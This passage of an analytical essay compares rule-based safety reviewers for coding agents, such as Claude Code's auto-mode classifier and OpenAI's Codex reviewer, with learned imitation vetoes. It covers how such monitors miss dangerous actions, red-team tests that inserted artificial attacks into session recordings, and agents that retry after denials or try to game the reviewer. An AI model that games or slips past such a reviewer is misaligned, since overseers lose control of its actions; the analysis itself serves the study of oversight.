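SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger have the same blind spot. With a rule-based reviewer, the effect appears when people revise the rules. Users add exceptions after repeated false alarms, but they have no reason to add a restriction after a miss that nobody notices. If complaints about false alarms were the only feedback, the reviewer would gradually become more permissive.

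Anthropic also looks for misses by logging incidents and examining flagged sessions, and both companies have people attack their reviewers. These methods find misses that someone has noticed or thought to test for. Random audits of approved actions could find others.

Letting the agent continue after a denial avoids interrupting the user, but if developers trained agents on whether they completed their tasks, the extra attempts could increase how often training rewards actions the reviewer should have blocked. The limits on repeated denials reduce this risk, and OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

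### Rules and imitation in unfamiliar cases

The bounds for a learned veto don't apply when a coding agent starts using a new deployment tool. But a written rule against unauthorised changes to a live service covers the tool from its first use, if the model can work out what the command does.

That condition doesn't always hold. A command may not reveal its effects, or the model may not know that a server with an ordinary name holds customer data. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if it lacked such context. Covariate shift can therefore still cause errors, but they come from how the model interprets an action rather than from the examples it learned from.

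A test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, suggests that missing context caused many of the misses. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic mainly responded by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A learned veto would probably have needed new labelled examples to improve this much.

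Claude Code's default rules are also cautious about unfamiliar destinations. The classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it, and treats everything else as external until the user lists it. Users can reduce false alarms by describing their own systems. Claude Code also blocks an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict.

Rules cover only dangers that someone has thought of. The March version had more than twenty rules for what to block, and the current documentation lists over forty kinds of action. Some entries apply only to recent versions of Claude Code, so Anthropic has evidently kept finding gaps. Engineers can close a gap by adding a sentence, without collecting labels, but they may not learn of the gap until an agent has done damage.

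Imitation has an advantage when people know more than they have written down. A team may know which branches are safe to delete without having written a rule, and a model trained on its careful decisions could learn to recognise them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported comparing its reviewer with a model trained on such decisions. The evidence favours written rules over imitating routine clicks, but it doesn't show how written rules compare with imitating an attentive expert.

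A reviewer that follows written rules also needs new tests when the agent changes. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The agents that propose the actions have also changed since March. The old figure could be too high or too low for the current system, and finding out which requires testing on new cases with carefully checked labels.
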